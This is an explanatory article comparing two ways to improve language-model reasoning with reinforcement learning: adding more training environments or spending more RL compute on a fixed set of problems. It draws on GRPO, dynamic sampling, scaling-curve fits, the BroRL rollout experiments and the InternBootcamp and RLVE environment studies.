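# Do More Training Environments Improve Language-Model Reasoning More Than Extra RL Compute on a Fixed Set of Tasks?

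## What is a training environment, and what does it mean for reasoning to generalise?

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict text from an enormous collection, then train it to follow instructions and work through problems. In reinforcement learning (RL), one method for this later stage, the model attempts a problem and receives a score, and training makes the kind of answer that scored well more likely. When a program does the scoring, by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running code against tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which used a checking function to replace the reward model used in earlier practice, a separate network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

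A developer who has trained a model this way and wants it to reason better has two broad options. One is to continue training on the existing problems, with more steps, more attempts at each problem or longer answers. The other is to build new kinds of problem, which mainly requires skilled labour, whereas further training mainly uses computer time. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) drew attention to this choice by reporting that training on 400 kinds of generated problem raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score across six benchmarks by 3.37 points, while continuing its original training raised it by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much compute. Judging such a result requires knowing what happens in a training step, what counts as a new kind of problem, and how much the test differs from the training material.

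### What happens in one training step

Each training step begins with a batch of problems. For each problem, the model samples several complete answers, called rollouts, which differ because sampling is random. Sixteen rollouts per problem is common. Zeng and colleagues use that number, as does *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), a recent refinement of the method. A checker gives every rollout a reward. The training code then subtracts the average reward for that problem from each rollout's reward. The difference, called the advantage, sets the direction and strength of the update.

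This group comparison is the core of an algorithm called GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second network to estimate how well an answer was likely to do. GRPO drops that network. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an answer's worth is entirely relative to the other answers to the same prompt. For rollout *i* with reward *r*ᵢ:

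advantageᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose that 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58. The update makes every token in the four correct answers somewhat more probable and every token in the twelve wrong answers somewhat less probable. The advantage of a correct rollout is larger when fewer rollouts are correct. If only one had been correct, its advantage would have been +3.87, and each of the fifteen failures would have had an advantage of −0.26.

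If all sixteen answers are correct, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all sixteen are wrong. In both cases the model learns nothing from the problem, although training uses as much computation on it as on any other.

Implementations differ in how they scale rewards after subtracting the group mean. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all. The three methods performed similarly on a model of 8 billion parameters. Because all three subtract the group mean, a group whose answers all receive the same reward provides no learning signal. Most implementations also limit how far one update can move a token's probability. Under the usual limit of 20 per cent, a token with probability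 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the main alternative to RLVR, trains a model to imitate worked solutions. In the notation that Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) use for both methods in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, SFT gives every token of the solution a weight of 1. In RLVR, the model generates the answers itself, and the weights depend on the outcome and can be negative. RLVR can therefore reinforce only answers the model already produces sometimes, so the choice of training problems matters a good deal.

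The standard remedy for uniform groups is dynamic sampling, which a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University described in *DAPO* (2025). The training code discards problems whose rollouts are all right or all wrong and keeps drawing new ones until the batch is full. Khatri and colleagues adopted a simpler variant that discards these problems without refilling the batch. Zeng and colleagues use the term "effective prompt ratio" for the share of problems kept. Their batches hold 128 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 2,048 rollouts. Filling a batch takes about 4,100 rollouts at a ratio of 50 per cent and about 20,500 at 10 per cent.

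The chance that dynamic sampling keeps a problem depends on the model's probability *p* of solving it in one attempt. A group of sixteen attempts includes both successes and failures with probability 1 − *p*¹⁶ − (1 − *p*)¹⁶, which is 99 per cent when *p* is 0.25 but only 15 per cent when *p* is 0.01 or 0.99. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that dynamic sampling therefore tends to discard the hardest problems along with the easiest, so training concentrates on those of medium difficulty. Dynamic sampling also cannot create useful problems when the collection has run out of them.

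### The parts of an environment

A training environment for a reasoning model is a program that generates problems of one kind and checks the answers. Zeng and colleagues define it as an input template, a problem generator and a verifier. The template is the fixed wording of the question, with gaps that the generator fills at random. The verifier turns the model's output into a reward. They also add a difficulty level, a whole number from zero upwards, which the generator takes as a setting. In their method, the level rises as the model masters the current one. They require that anyone who can solve the harder problems can also solve the easier ones.

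Other libraries are built in much the same way. In *InternBootcamp* (2025), each environment is a "bootcamp" with a case generator, a prompt function and a verify function. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 generators, with separate settings for difficulty, structure, and surface features such as variable names.

Array sorting is the simplest example. The template is an instruction to sort a list of numbers in ascending order. The generator makes a list whose length grows as roughly 3 × 1.1ᵈ at level *d*, from three numbers at level 0 to about twenty at level 20. The verifier sorts the list with an ordinary program and counts the positions where the model's output matches. The reward is the matching fraction raised to the tenth power, so nine positions out of ten earn about 0.35 and five out of ten earn about 0.001. An output that is not a list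 of numbers earns −1. Because of the partial credit, sixteen wrong answers can still receive different rewards, in which case the group provides some training signal.

Sorting numbers does not require a language model, but Zeng and colleagues want the model to learn the procedure. They compare the exercise to teaching a pupil long multiplication when calculators exist. The environment can check the model's answers by running code, which the model is not allowed to do.

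Sudoku has a different advantage, which is that a program can create and check puzzles without solving them. Solving can be extremely slow for large grids. The generator starts from a complete, valid grid, shuffles it by swapping rows and columns in permitted ways and relabelling the digits, and then blanks out some cells. The verifier checks that each row, column and box of the finished grid contains every digit once. It doesn't need a stored solution, which is useful because a puzzle made this way may have several.

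The integration environment builds each problem from its answer. The generator creates a random function *F*, differentiates it, and shows the model only the derivative. The model must supply a function with that derivative, and the verifier differentiates the answer and compares. Differentiation is mechanical but integration is not, and a function picked at random may have no integral that ordinary functions can express. A generator that started from the question would therefore often produce problems it could not mark. Such an environment can in principle set problems that its own author could not solve.

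A single environment can supply a practically unlimited number of problems. The sorting generator, for example, can produce any of the 10²⁰ lists of ten whole numbers between 1 and 100, but they all call for the same procedure. The dataset behind the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the *RLVE* comparison has only about 136,000 problems, but they span mathematics, coding, logic, science and instruction following. Adding data is therefore different from adding environments, because a large collection can cover fewer kinds of problem than a small one.

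### Three meanings of "environment scaling"

Researchers use the phrase for at least three activities. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) is a position paper about AI agents, which are models that act through tools or a computer screen. It separates these activities by what each adds to training.

Zhang and colleagues define an environment as an executable set of rules that specifies the possible states, the actions available, how actions change the state, what the agent observes, and what signals come back. They count two programs as one environment if no agent could tell them apart by interacting with them, however different their code. For an agent that uses one shopping website, recording more attempts at the same errands is trajectory scaling. Writing new errands for the same site, such as returning an item or finding the cheapest delivery,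 is task scaling. They use "environment scaling" only for building a site that behaves differently, with other controls, consequences or feedback.

By that standard, much reasoning research is arguably task scaling. In the sorting, Sudoku and integration environments, the model reads one text, writes one text and receives one score. Moving from sorting to Sudoku changes the goal and the check, both of which Zhang and colleagues count as part of the task. *InternBootcamp* describes its own growth as "task scaling". The vocabulary has not settled since. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on computer-use agents, divides the work into scaling intents, environments and verifiers. There, scaling environments means building the files, applications or local websites that a request needs, and each of the three routes produces a complete task.

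For reasoning models, the practical definition of environment scaling is the looser one used by Zeng and colleagues, which is adding generators for new kinds of problem. The stricter definition still matters because evidence that more puzzle generators help a model reason through written problems does not necessarily apply to agents that must cope with unfamiliar tools. Zhang and colleagues also concede that if an agent will only ever face one stable interface, more tasks within it may deliver most of the benefit.

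### Four levels of generalisation

Reasoning generalises when training improves a model's performance on tasks it did not train on. A claim of generalisation is stronger the more those tasks differ from the training tasks.

The test closest to training uses new problems from the same environments, such as new lists for a model that has already sorted thousands like them. Zeng and colleagues set aside 4,000 such problems in one experiment. The equivalent for an ordinary dataset is to hold back a random portion, as Khatri and colleagues did with 1,000 of some 53,000 problems. Success on this kind of test shows that the model has learned a procedure rather than a list of answers, but it can also reflect learning the required answer format. Stojanovski and colleagues attribute part of the steep early rise in their training rewards to the model learning that format, and their test scores count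 only correctness.

The next level is held-out environments, which are whole kinds of problem that the developer keeps out of training. Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 of their 400 environments at random and drew 50 problems from the five lowest difficulty levels of each, 2,500 in all. The model answers each problem once, so a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about one point, and smaller differences mean little. Held-out environments can still resemble the training ones, because a random split tends to put similar ones in both sets. For example, the test set contains SkyscraperPuzzle, CountdownClose and DoubleStackSorting, while the largest training collection in that experiment contains SkyscraperSumPuzzle, CountdownEqual and SingleStackSorting.

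Public benchmarks use problems written by people or drawn from other sources outside the project, so their wording doesn't come from the training templates. The six in *RLVE* cover mathematics (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, OMEGA-500 and OlympiadBench), programming (LiveCodeBench) and logic (BBEH). Results also depend on the scoring rule. For AIME, *RLVE* reports the average score over 64 answers per problem. For LiveCodeBench, it reports pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct, which is a more forgiving measure.

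The last level is other domains, meaning kinds of work that training did not touch. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on one category of generator, such as algorithms, and tested it on others, such as geometry. They started with held-out tasks in the same category, then moved to other categories, then to public benchmarks. Their order is as defensible as the one here, although for a model trained on algebra generators, a public algebra test may well be closer to its training than a board-game puzzle from the same library.

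### Where RL compute goes

The option of training longer also covers several different purchases. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, count compute in rollouts and split the total into three factors:

total rollouts = problems per batch × rollouts per problem × number of updates

A run with 128 problems per batch, 16 rollouts per problem and 400 updates uses 819,200 rollouts, not counting any that dynamic sampling discards. A developer with twice the budget could double any one of the three. Cheng and colleagues count rollouts rather than tokens because nobody can reliably predict how long the answers will become during training. Longer answers also take more compute, however, and Khatri and colleagues include answer length among their axes, along with batch size, rollouts per problem and model size. The usual common unit is the GPU-hour, which is one graphics processor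 working for one hour. Individual runs in *RLVE* took roughly 350 to 1,500 GPU-hours.

With enough updates, training on a fixed dataset starts to repeat problems. Khatri and colleagues' basic set-up uses 48 problems per batch from a training set of about 52,000, so the model has trained on every problem after roughly 1,100 updates, and any further compute goes to repeat passes over the same problems.

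The number of environments appears in neither list. With a fixed budget, adding environments means training less on each one. A developer can spend 819,200 rollouts on one environment or spread them over 256, which gives each about 3,200 rollouts, enough for 200 problems.

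## What does more RL compute achieve on a fixed set of tasks?

More training on a fixed set of problems usually raises a model's score, but each doubling of compute eventually adds less than the one before. The most detailed measurements come from Khatri and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training recipes, mostly on one set of about 53,000 maths problems. A recipe is every training choice except the model and the data, such as the update formula, the batch size and the maximum answer length. Most runs used a model with 8 billion parameters. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used (on older chips) for the RL training of R1-Zero.

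### A curve with a ceiling

Every 100 steps, Khatri and colleagues tested the model on the 1,000 problems they had held out of the collection, sampling 16 answers to each. The average share of correct answers is the pass rate. They then fitted this curve to the results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)ᴮ)

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit, so A − R₀ is the maximum possible gain. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain. The exponent B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

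Suppose B is 1 and C_mid is 4,000 GPU-hours. At 4,000 hours the divisor is 1 + 1, so the run has achieved half of its possible gain. At 16,000 hours the divisor is 1 + ¼ and the run has achieved 80 per cent, and at 64,000 hours it is 1 + 1/16 and the run has achieved 94 per cent. The last 48,000 hours use three quarters of the budget and add about a seventh of the gain.

The 100,000-hour run followed a steeper curve, with a ceiling of 0.645, a B of 1.70 and a C_mid of about 10,900 hours. Those figures implied that it had made 93 per cent of its possible gain by 50,000 hours and 98 per cent by the end, so the second 50,000 hours added about three percentage points at most. Khatri and colleagues had fitted the curve to only the first half of the run, and the second half was close to the prediction. A power law, the usual choice for the earlier stage in which models learn to predict text, did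 much worse. Fitted to the same first half, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every held-out problem every time.

The formula applies to one model and one dataset at a time. It has no term for the number or variety of problems, so it cannot predict what a new kind of problem would add. It also describes only performance on held-out problems from the same dataset. In most runs, the first pass over the training problems took about 1,500 GPU-hours, so a run of 16,000 GPU-hours amounts to roughly ten passes.

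### The recipe moves the ceiling

Changes to the training recipe moved the fitted ceiling, A, even when the model and the data stayed the same, so A is not the most that a model can learn from a dataset. The clearest case involved numerical precision. RL systems commonly run two copies of the model, one to generate answers and one to compute updates. Their software calculates slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the update formula is sensitive to these mismatches. When Khatri and colleagues switched the model's final layer to 32-bit arithmetic in both copies, A rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

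That figure also depends on the rest of the recipe. The finished recipe, ScaleRL, combines the precision fix with several other improvements. Removing the fix from ScaleRL made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, apparently because the other components had made the model less sensitive to the mismatch.

The table gives the fitted values for several versions of ScaleRL. Three identical runs produced ceilings that varied by up to 0.015, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences below about 0.02 as noise.

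| Version of ScaleRL | C_mid (GPU-hours) | Ceiling (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 0.610 |
| Longer answers (about 32,000 tokens, up from 14,000) | 11,272 | 0.645 |
| Larger batch (2,048, up from 768) | 10,909 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 4,242 | 0.710 |
| Maths and code together, maths score | 2,896 | 0.595 |
| Maths and code together, code score | 1,675 | 0.615 |

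Longer answers and larger batches both raised the performance ceiling, but the model took more than four times as long to get halfway to it. A developer who compared the versions after a short run would therefore have chosen the one with the lower ceiling. The larger model had the highest ceiling, and it passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

The joint run on maths and code is the closest the study comes to testing variety. Its maths ceiling was 0.595, compared with 0.610 for maths alone. The difference is within the noise, so adding code problems neither raised nor clearly lowered the maths ceiling. The maths score also reached its halfway point only slightly later, after 2,896 hours instead of 2,542, even though part of the compute went to code. Khatri and colleagues call these results preliminary, and one extra domain adds only a little variety.

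They also tracked public benchmarks, including the AIME 2024 competition problems. Benchmark scores generally rose with the held-out pass rate, but in runs with small batches they stopped improving early while the held-out pass rate kept climbing. So the curve can reflect real progress on the training distribution that doesn't carry over to other tests, and a developer watching only the held-out problems wouldn't see that it doesn't.

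### Why a straight line often fits as well

Many researchers describe the returns to RL compute with a simpler rule, in which every tenfold increase adds the same number of points:

R(C) = R_ref + b × log₁₀(C ÷ C_ref)

R_ref is the score at a reference amount of compute, C_ref, and b is the gain in score per tenfold increase in compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives this log-linear rule from the S-shaped curve, as the straight line that best matches a short stretch of it.

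In the earlier illustration, with B at 1 and C_mid at 4,000 hours, the run has 20 per cent of its possible gain at 1,000 hours, 33 per cent at 2,000, 50 per cent at 4,000, 67 per cent at 8,000 and 80 per cent at 16,000. Each of these doublings adds between 13 and 17 percentage points, so the curve is close to a straight line when compute is plotted on a log scale. The next two doublings add only 9 and 5 percentage points. A line fitted to the first five values would predict about 110 per cent of the possible gain at 64,000 hours, where the curve gives 94 per cent.

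This makes ceilings hard to estimate. Shen and colleagues trained small chess-playing models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters. Among the sizes they ran through RL, only the 20-million-parameter model had data that gave a reliable estimate of the ceiling, so they used the straight line for the rest. Even then, the fitted slopes became misleadingly shallow when a strong model neared the maximum score on an easy test.

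Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two rules directly in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 48,000 maths problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Over the first 200 steps, both rules fitted the scores almost perfectly and were often nearly indistinguishable. When training continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the maths-only run stayed closer to the straight line. The run with added code flattened, as the S-shaped curve predicted, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores.

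If variety always postponed saturation, the mixed run should have kept improving after the other levelled off. It did not, which is a reason for caution about simple versions of the argument for more environments. The evidence is weak, though, because there was only one run per mixture and coding problems made up less than a tenth of the data. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning benchmarks than for maths.

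Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted a curve with no ceiling on performance. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on maths problems and found that the logarithm of the error rate fell linearly with the logarithm of compute. Taken literally, this fit implies that unlimited training would bring the error to zero. But their 72-billion-parameter model still failed about 41 per cent of the held-out problems at its best, and over a range like that, curves with and without a ceiling can both fit well.

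*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle et al., 2026) argues against expecting scaling laws to hold for every RL environment. It studied agents that learn to play video games, not language models. In one game, performance followed a smooth trend overall, but the best model size for a given compute budget fell over part of the range before rising again.

### A plateau after 3,000 steps

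In the best-known case of a model that stopped improving, NVIDIA researchers applied ProRL, a recipe for unusually long RL runs, to a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The training problems covered maths, code, science, instruction following, and the puzzles of REASONING GYM. After 3,000 steps the model had levelled off. The RLVE comparison uses continued training of this model as its baseline.

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training the 3,000-step model in two ways on the same families of task. One run kept ProRL's 16 rollouts per problem, and the other, called BroRL, used 512. Each ran on 64 H100 GPUs, and the table gives wall-clock hours, so 100 hours is 6,400 GPU-hours. The rollout totals include rollouts that dynamic sampling later discarded.

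| Run | Rollouts per problem | Problems per step | Extra steps | Rollouts (millions) | Hours | Maths | Code | REASONING GYM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16 | 512 | – | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| ProRL | 16 | 512 | 225 | 4.4 | 56.3 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| ProRL | 16 | 512 | 535 | 10.4 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| BroRL | 512 | 128 | 107 | 11.2 | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
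| BroRL | 512 | 128 | 134 | 14.1 | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| BroRL | 512 | 128 | 191 | 20.0 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

With 16 rollouts, the model improved a little at first. Between 225 and 535 extra steps, its maths score fell slightly and its REASONING GYM score lost most of its earlier gain, while its code score rose slightly. With 512 rollouts, all three averages rose at every checkpoint.

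BroRL looks better than ProRL whether one counts hours or rollouts. After 98 hours, BroRL scored higher on all three measures than ProRL did after 134 hours. The 107-step BroRL checkpoint and the 535-step ProRL checkpoint used similar numbers of rollouts, about 11 million and 10 million. BroRL scored 0.6 points higher in maths, 0.6 higher in code and 1.3 higher on REASONING GYM.

These differences are small, and the maths average is an unreliable measure of them. It weights six benchmarks equally, and one of them, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions. BroRL's final checkpoint beat the starting model by 7.9 points on AIME 2024 and by 1.3 points on the average. Nearly all of the average gain comes from AIME 2024, since gains and losses on the other five benchmarks almost cancelled out. The code result is more reliable because scores rose on all four coding benchmarks, by 1.6 to 3.1 points.

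Liu and colleagues also pooled more than 10,000 individual problems and compared the two continuations after about 140 hours each. BroRL's pass@1 was 0.33 percentage points higher. Pooling gives the 30 AIME questions very little weight, which helps explain why this gap is smaller than those in the table. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.000001), but the test accounts only for chance variation between problems, not variation between training runs. Liu and colleagues point out that gains from a strong starting model over about 100 steps are bound to be modest.

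### Why more rollouts might help

*BroRL* analyzes theoretically how a training step affects tokens that the model did not sample. It considers a single position in an answer, where some tokens are correct and the rest are wrong. The step makes sampled correct tokens more probable and sampled wrong ones less probable, and both changes shift probability towards correct tokens as a group. Unsampled tokens receive no reward, but their probabilities still change because all the probabilities must add up to one.

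That movement can help or hurt. When the sampled tokens earn positive reward on balance, the update lowers the probability of the unsampled ones. If the model had put much of its unsampled probability on correct tokens, the update makes those correct answers less likely. When the reward is negative on balance, the update raises the probability of unsampled tokens, and wrong ones may gain.

Drawing more samples reduces this problem because fewer tokens go unsampled. In the theorem, a token with probability *p* contributes to the uncertain part of the change, on average, in proportion to *p*²(1 − *p*)ᴺ, where *N* is the number of samples. A token with a probability of 1 per cent has an 85 per cent chance of going unsampled in 16 samples and a 0.6 per cent chance in 512. As *N* grows, the uncertain part shrinks and the two helpful effects dominate. Liu and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation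 with 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct. Some correct tokens lost probability during training when there were few samples, but none did when there were very many.

The proof covers one update to one token choice. A real answer contains thousands of choices, and whether one token was "correct" may depend on all the tokens after it. The theorem plausibly explains the result but doesn't establish the cause.

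A simpler reason is that large groups are less often all right or all wrong. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, the chance that a group includes a success rises from 15 per cent with 16 rollouts to over 99 per cent with 512, so hard problems in the existing collection come back into use. Consistent with this, the effective prompt ratio was 41 per cent with 16 rollouts and 62 per cent with 512. The hardware also generated 72 answers a second with large groups instead of 37, which is how BroRL fitted more rollouts into less time.

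A third possibility is that part of BroRL's advantage came from batch size alone. Each BroRL step used a quarter as many problems but 32 times as many rollouts per problem, so each batch was eight times larger (65,536 answers instead of 8,192), and Liu and colleagues raised the learning rate to suit. In the ScaleRL experiments, larger batches raised the performance ceiling, but when Khatri and colleagues kept the batch size fixed and varied the rollouts per problem from 8 to 32, the curves barely changed. Liu and colleagues tested only 16 and 512 rollouts per problem, so their results don't settle how much batch size contributed.

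### How often a model can reuse the same problems

A fixed set would run out quickly if a model could learn from each problem only once. Tan and colleagues tested how much a model can learn from repeated problems. They held constant the total number of problems processed, counting repeats, and varied how many were distinct. For example, one run might use a full set once, while another might use a twenty-fifth of it 25 times. Every subset had the same mix of difficulty, and the problems in every run went from easy to hard.

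Repeating the training problems up to 25 times did not significantly increase the error on held-out maths problems. At 100 repetitions the model was clearly overfitting, learning features of the particular problems that didn't help with new ones. A 16,000-hour ScaleRL run makes roughly ten passes over its problems, well below 25.

This finding concerns the number of problems and gives little evidence about the number of kinds of problem, because a random fraction of a large maths collection still contains algebra, geometry and probability. A developer can infer that collecting 25 times as many similar maths problems may be a poor use of money, but can't infer the same about adding a new environment.

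In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of a single problem. With the best choice of problem, the model's average score across six maths benchmarks rose from 17.6 to 35.7. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave 35.9, and training on two problems gave 36.6.

One of the successful problems asks for the wind speed that would produce a certain pressure on a sail. It isn't especially hard, and the untrained model usually completed every step except the last, a cube root. The recorded answer of 12.8 is slightly wrong (the correct value is about 12.7). The model was solving the problem nearly every time before training step 100, yet its benchmark average rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. It eventually overfit, and its answers to the sail problem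 became multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation, while its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate.

The model's continued improvement after mastering its only problem is puzzling, because a group of answers that are all correct provides no training signal. An extra term in the training formula that rewards varied output seems to partly explain the improvement. Without that term, progress largely stopped after about step 150.

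When Wang and colleagues trained with this term alone and no reward for correct answers, the score on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from 36.0 to 63.4. Full training on the sail problem raised it to 74.8. Rewarding the model for the answer 929725, which it never produced, still gave 64.4. A large part of the improvement evidently came from changes that have little to do with learning maths. Wang and colleagues attribute much of it to format, since the untrained model often failed to present a final answer properly. They found that format accounts for a similarly large share of the gain from the full set.

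A model that has already learned to reason at length has less of this easy improvement left. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate a stronger reasoner. Training on one problem raised its score on the AMC 2023 competition problems from 60.9 to 71.6, and training on the full 1,209 raised it to 80.6. This result is probably the better guide for a developer whose model has already been through a long RL run.

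Follow-up work suggests that the problem's content also matters. *One Sample to Rule Them All (2026)* reports that training on a single maths problem improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. It also reports that a synthetic problem combining several disciplines worked better than any natural one, so breadth seems to help even when the training set is a single problem.

### What "saturated" means

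Liu and colleagues called the ProRL model saturated, then improved it by changing the training recipe, without adding a new family of tasks. The plateau therefore depended on the recipe as well as the model and the problems.

A flat stretch late in training is also weaker evidence of a ceiling than it appears. After 3,000 steps, another 535 is an increase of 18 per cent, or about a quarter of a doubling. If returns follow the logarithm of compute, even a run that is still improving should gain very little from those extra steps, and random variation between checkpoints can easily hide the gain. To establish a ceiling, a developer would need to train for several times as long.

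Falling scores may indicate a fault in the training process. Khatri and colleagues' initial recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours because more than a tenth of the answers were cut off at the length limit. Models trained with recipes that kept cut-offs rare continued to improve on the same problems for far longer.

Whether a model counts as saturated also depends on the test. The model trained on the sail problem could no longer improve on its training set, but its benchmark scores were still rising. Conversely, as Tan and colleagues trained their models on maths, scores on new maths problems kept improving, but scores on code and science barely moved, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

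Performance can still saturate on a fixed set of tasks. On a few benchmarks, neither 16 nor 512 rollouts produced consistent gains. Liu and colleagues suggest that 512 may be too few for the hardest problems. It is equally possible that the five task families could not teach the missing skills, in which case no number of rollouts would have helped. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because both continuations of training used the same task families.

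## Does adding environments help when the amount of training stays the same?

Researchers can separate the effect of variety from the effect of extra training by fixing the number of training steps and changing only the number of environments. Each environment then gets less training as more are added. In the two largest experiments of this kind, models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters scored higher when the same amount of training covered more environments. Smaller studies found weaker effects, and in some, the extra environments barely raised scores.

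### From 8 environments to 512

*InternBootcamp* drew random sets of 8, 32, 128 and 512 environments from a pool of 704 and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, separately on each set for up to 500 steps. Each step used 128 problems with 8 rollouts each, so a full run used 64,000 problems regardless of the number of environments. That is about 8,000 problems per environment with 8 environments, but only 125 with 512.

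The broad run still scored higher. The test, Bootcamp-Eval, contains 9,232 problems from 118 hand-picked environments, including ciphers, board puzzles and scientific tasks. After equal numbers of training steps, scores rose almost linearly as the training set grew from 8 environments to 512. Because a single set of 8 could be unusually good or bad, the researchers averaged the results from four different sets of that size.

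The researchers stopped the 8-environment runs early, at step 300, because filling each batch took too much extra generation. Training used dynamic sampling, which discards problems whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, and these problems became more common as training continued. By step 300, each environment had supplied about 4,800 usable problems. Runs with 32 or more environments needed little extra generation, so the runs used different amounts of compute for the same number of steps. This difference strengthens the result, because the runs with fewer environments generated more rollouts per step and still scored lower.

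The runs on eight environments may have saturated early because they ran out of problems at a useful difficulty, as Zeng and colleagues suggest. The difficulty settings did not change during training, so the model could master some problems and keep failing the rest. If this explanation is right, harder problems from the same eight environments might have kept those runs improving, and the broad run did better partly because it took longer to run out of useful problems.

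The test also favours large training sets. The researchers removed training problems that appeared in the test, but they acknowledge that the kinds of problem may overlap. If the pool of 704 environments contained all 118 test environments, a random set of 8 would include one or two of them on average, and a random set of 512 would include about 86. Because this overlap grows in proportion to the size of the set, the score could rise almost linearly even if models improved only on the kinds of problem they had practised.

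Training on many environments may also help a model start learning tasks that it can't learn alone. The 7B model made no progress when trained only on Hyperbaton (a word-order task), PropositionalLogicFormalization (turning statements into logical notation) or Wordscapes (a word puzzle). In the 512-environment mixture, it improved markedly on all three after about 300 steps, by which point it had practised an average of only 75 problems per environment. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails, so progress on other tasks may have raised its success rate enough for learning to begin. Overlap with the test doesn't explain these gains, since the model practised the same three tasks both alone and in the mixture, but three examples can't show how common this effect is.

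### From 1 environment to 256

Zeng and colleagues dealt with the overlap by setting aside 50 environments before they chose any for training. They then built four training sets, each containing all the smaller ones:

- The set of 1 contains only multiplication.
- The set of 4 adds division, sorting and a two-player number game called EuclidGame.
- The set of 16 adds twelve more, including finding shortest paths, satisfying a list of logical conditions and reading a grid of numbers in a spiral.
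- The set of 256 adds 240 more, drawn from the same library of 400.

They trained four models on each set. Qwen2.5-7B-Base had no reasoning training, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had been trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, and DeepScaleR-1.5B and ProRL-1.5B-v2 had already been trained with RL. For all four, the score on the held-out environments rose consistently as the number of training environments grew. By step 400, a model using the smallest set had trained on 51,200 multiplication problems, while one using the largest had trained on about 200 problems from each environment.

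Running out of new problems is a less likely explanation here. These environments get harder as the model improves, so the model trained on multiplication could move on to longer numbers instead of repeating problems it had mastered. Zeng and colleagues conclude that more data from the same source is not enough to improve general reasoning.

Luck in the scoring is also unlikely to explain the result. At 30 per cent accuracy, the standard error on the 2,500 test problems is about 0.9 points, so two equally good models could easily differ by a point or two. But if the size of the set made no difference, a model's four scores would rise with set size only one time in 24, and all four models would be very unlikely to show that order.

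The experiment is weaker evidence about variety in general, because all four models trained on the same sequence of sets, with 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments. It seems quite possible that multiplication was an unusually poor starting point for all of them, since it exercises one arithmetic procedure and the held-out test consists largely of counting problems, graph problems and puzzles. Scores might have started higher and risen less in a sequence that began with the logical conditions. Testing this would require several random sets of each size. The *InternBootcamp* team used several only for its smallest size, and Zeng and colleagues used only one set at every size.

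A milder overlap between training and test problems remains. One of the held-out environments involves finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. None of the 16 environments in the third set involves spanning trees, but the set of 256 includes at least three variants of the problem. Some of the gain between 16 and 256 environments may therefore come from practice on problems closely related to the test problems. That is a real benefit of a large collection, but a narrower one than better general reasoning.

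The runs also may not have used equal compute. They shared the same settings, but some kinds of problem need longer answers, which take more compute to generate. In *InternBootcamp*, the narrow runs clearly wasted more compute. In *RLVE*, the difference in compute could favour either the narrow or the broader runs.

### Smaller sets and outside tests

Both of those experiments tested models on problems generated by the same library as the training environments. Other researchers have compared smaller and larger sets of environments using public benchmarks and found less impressive differences.

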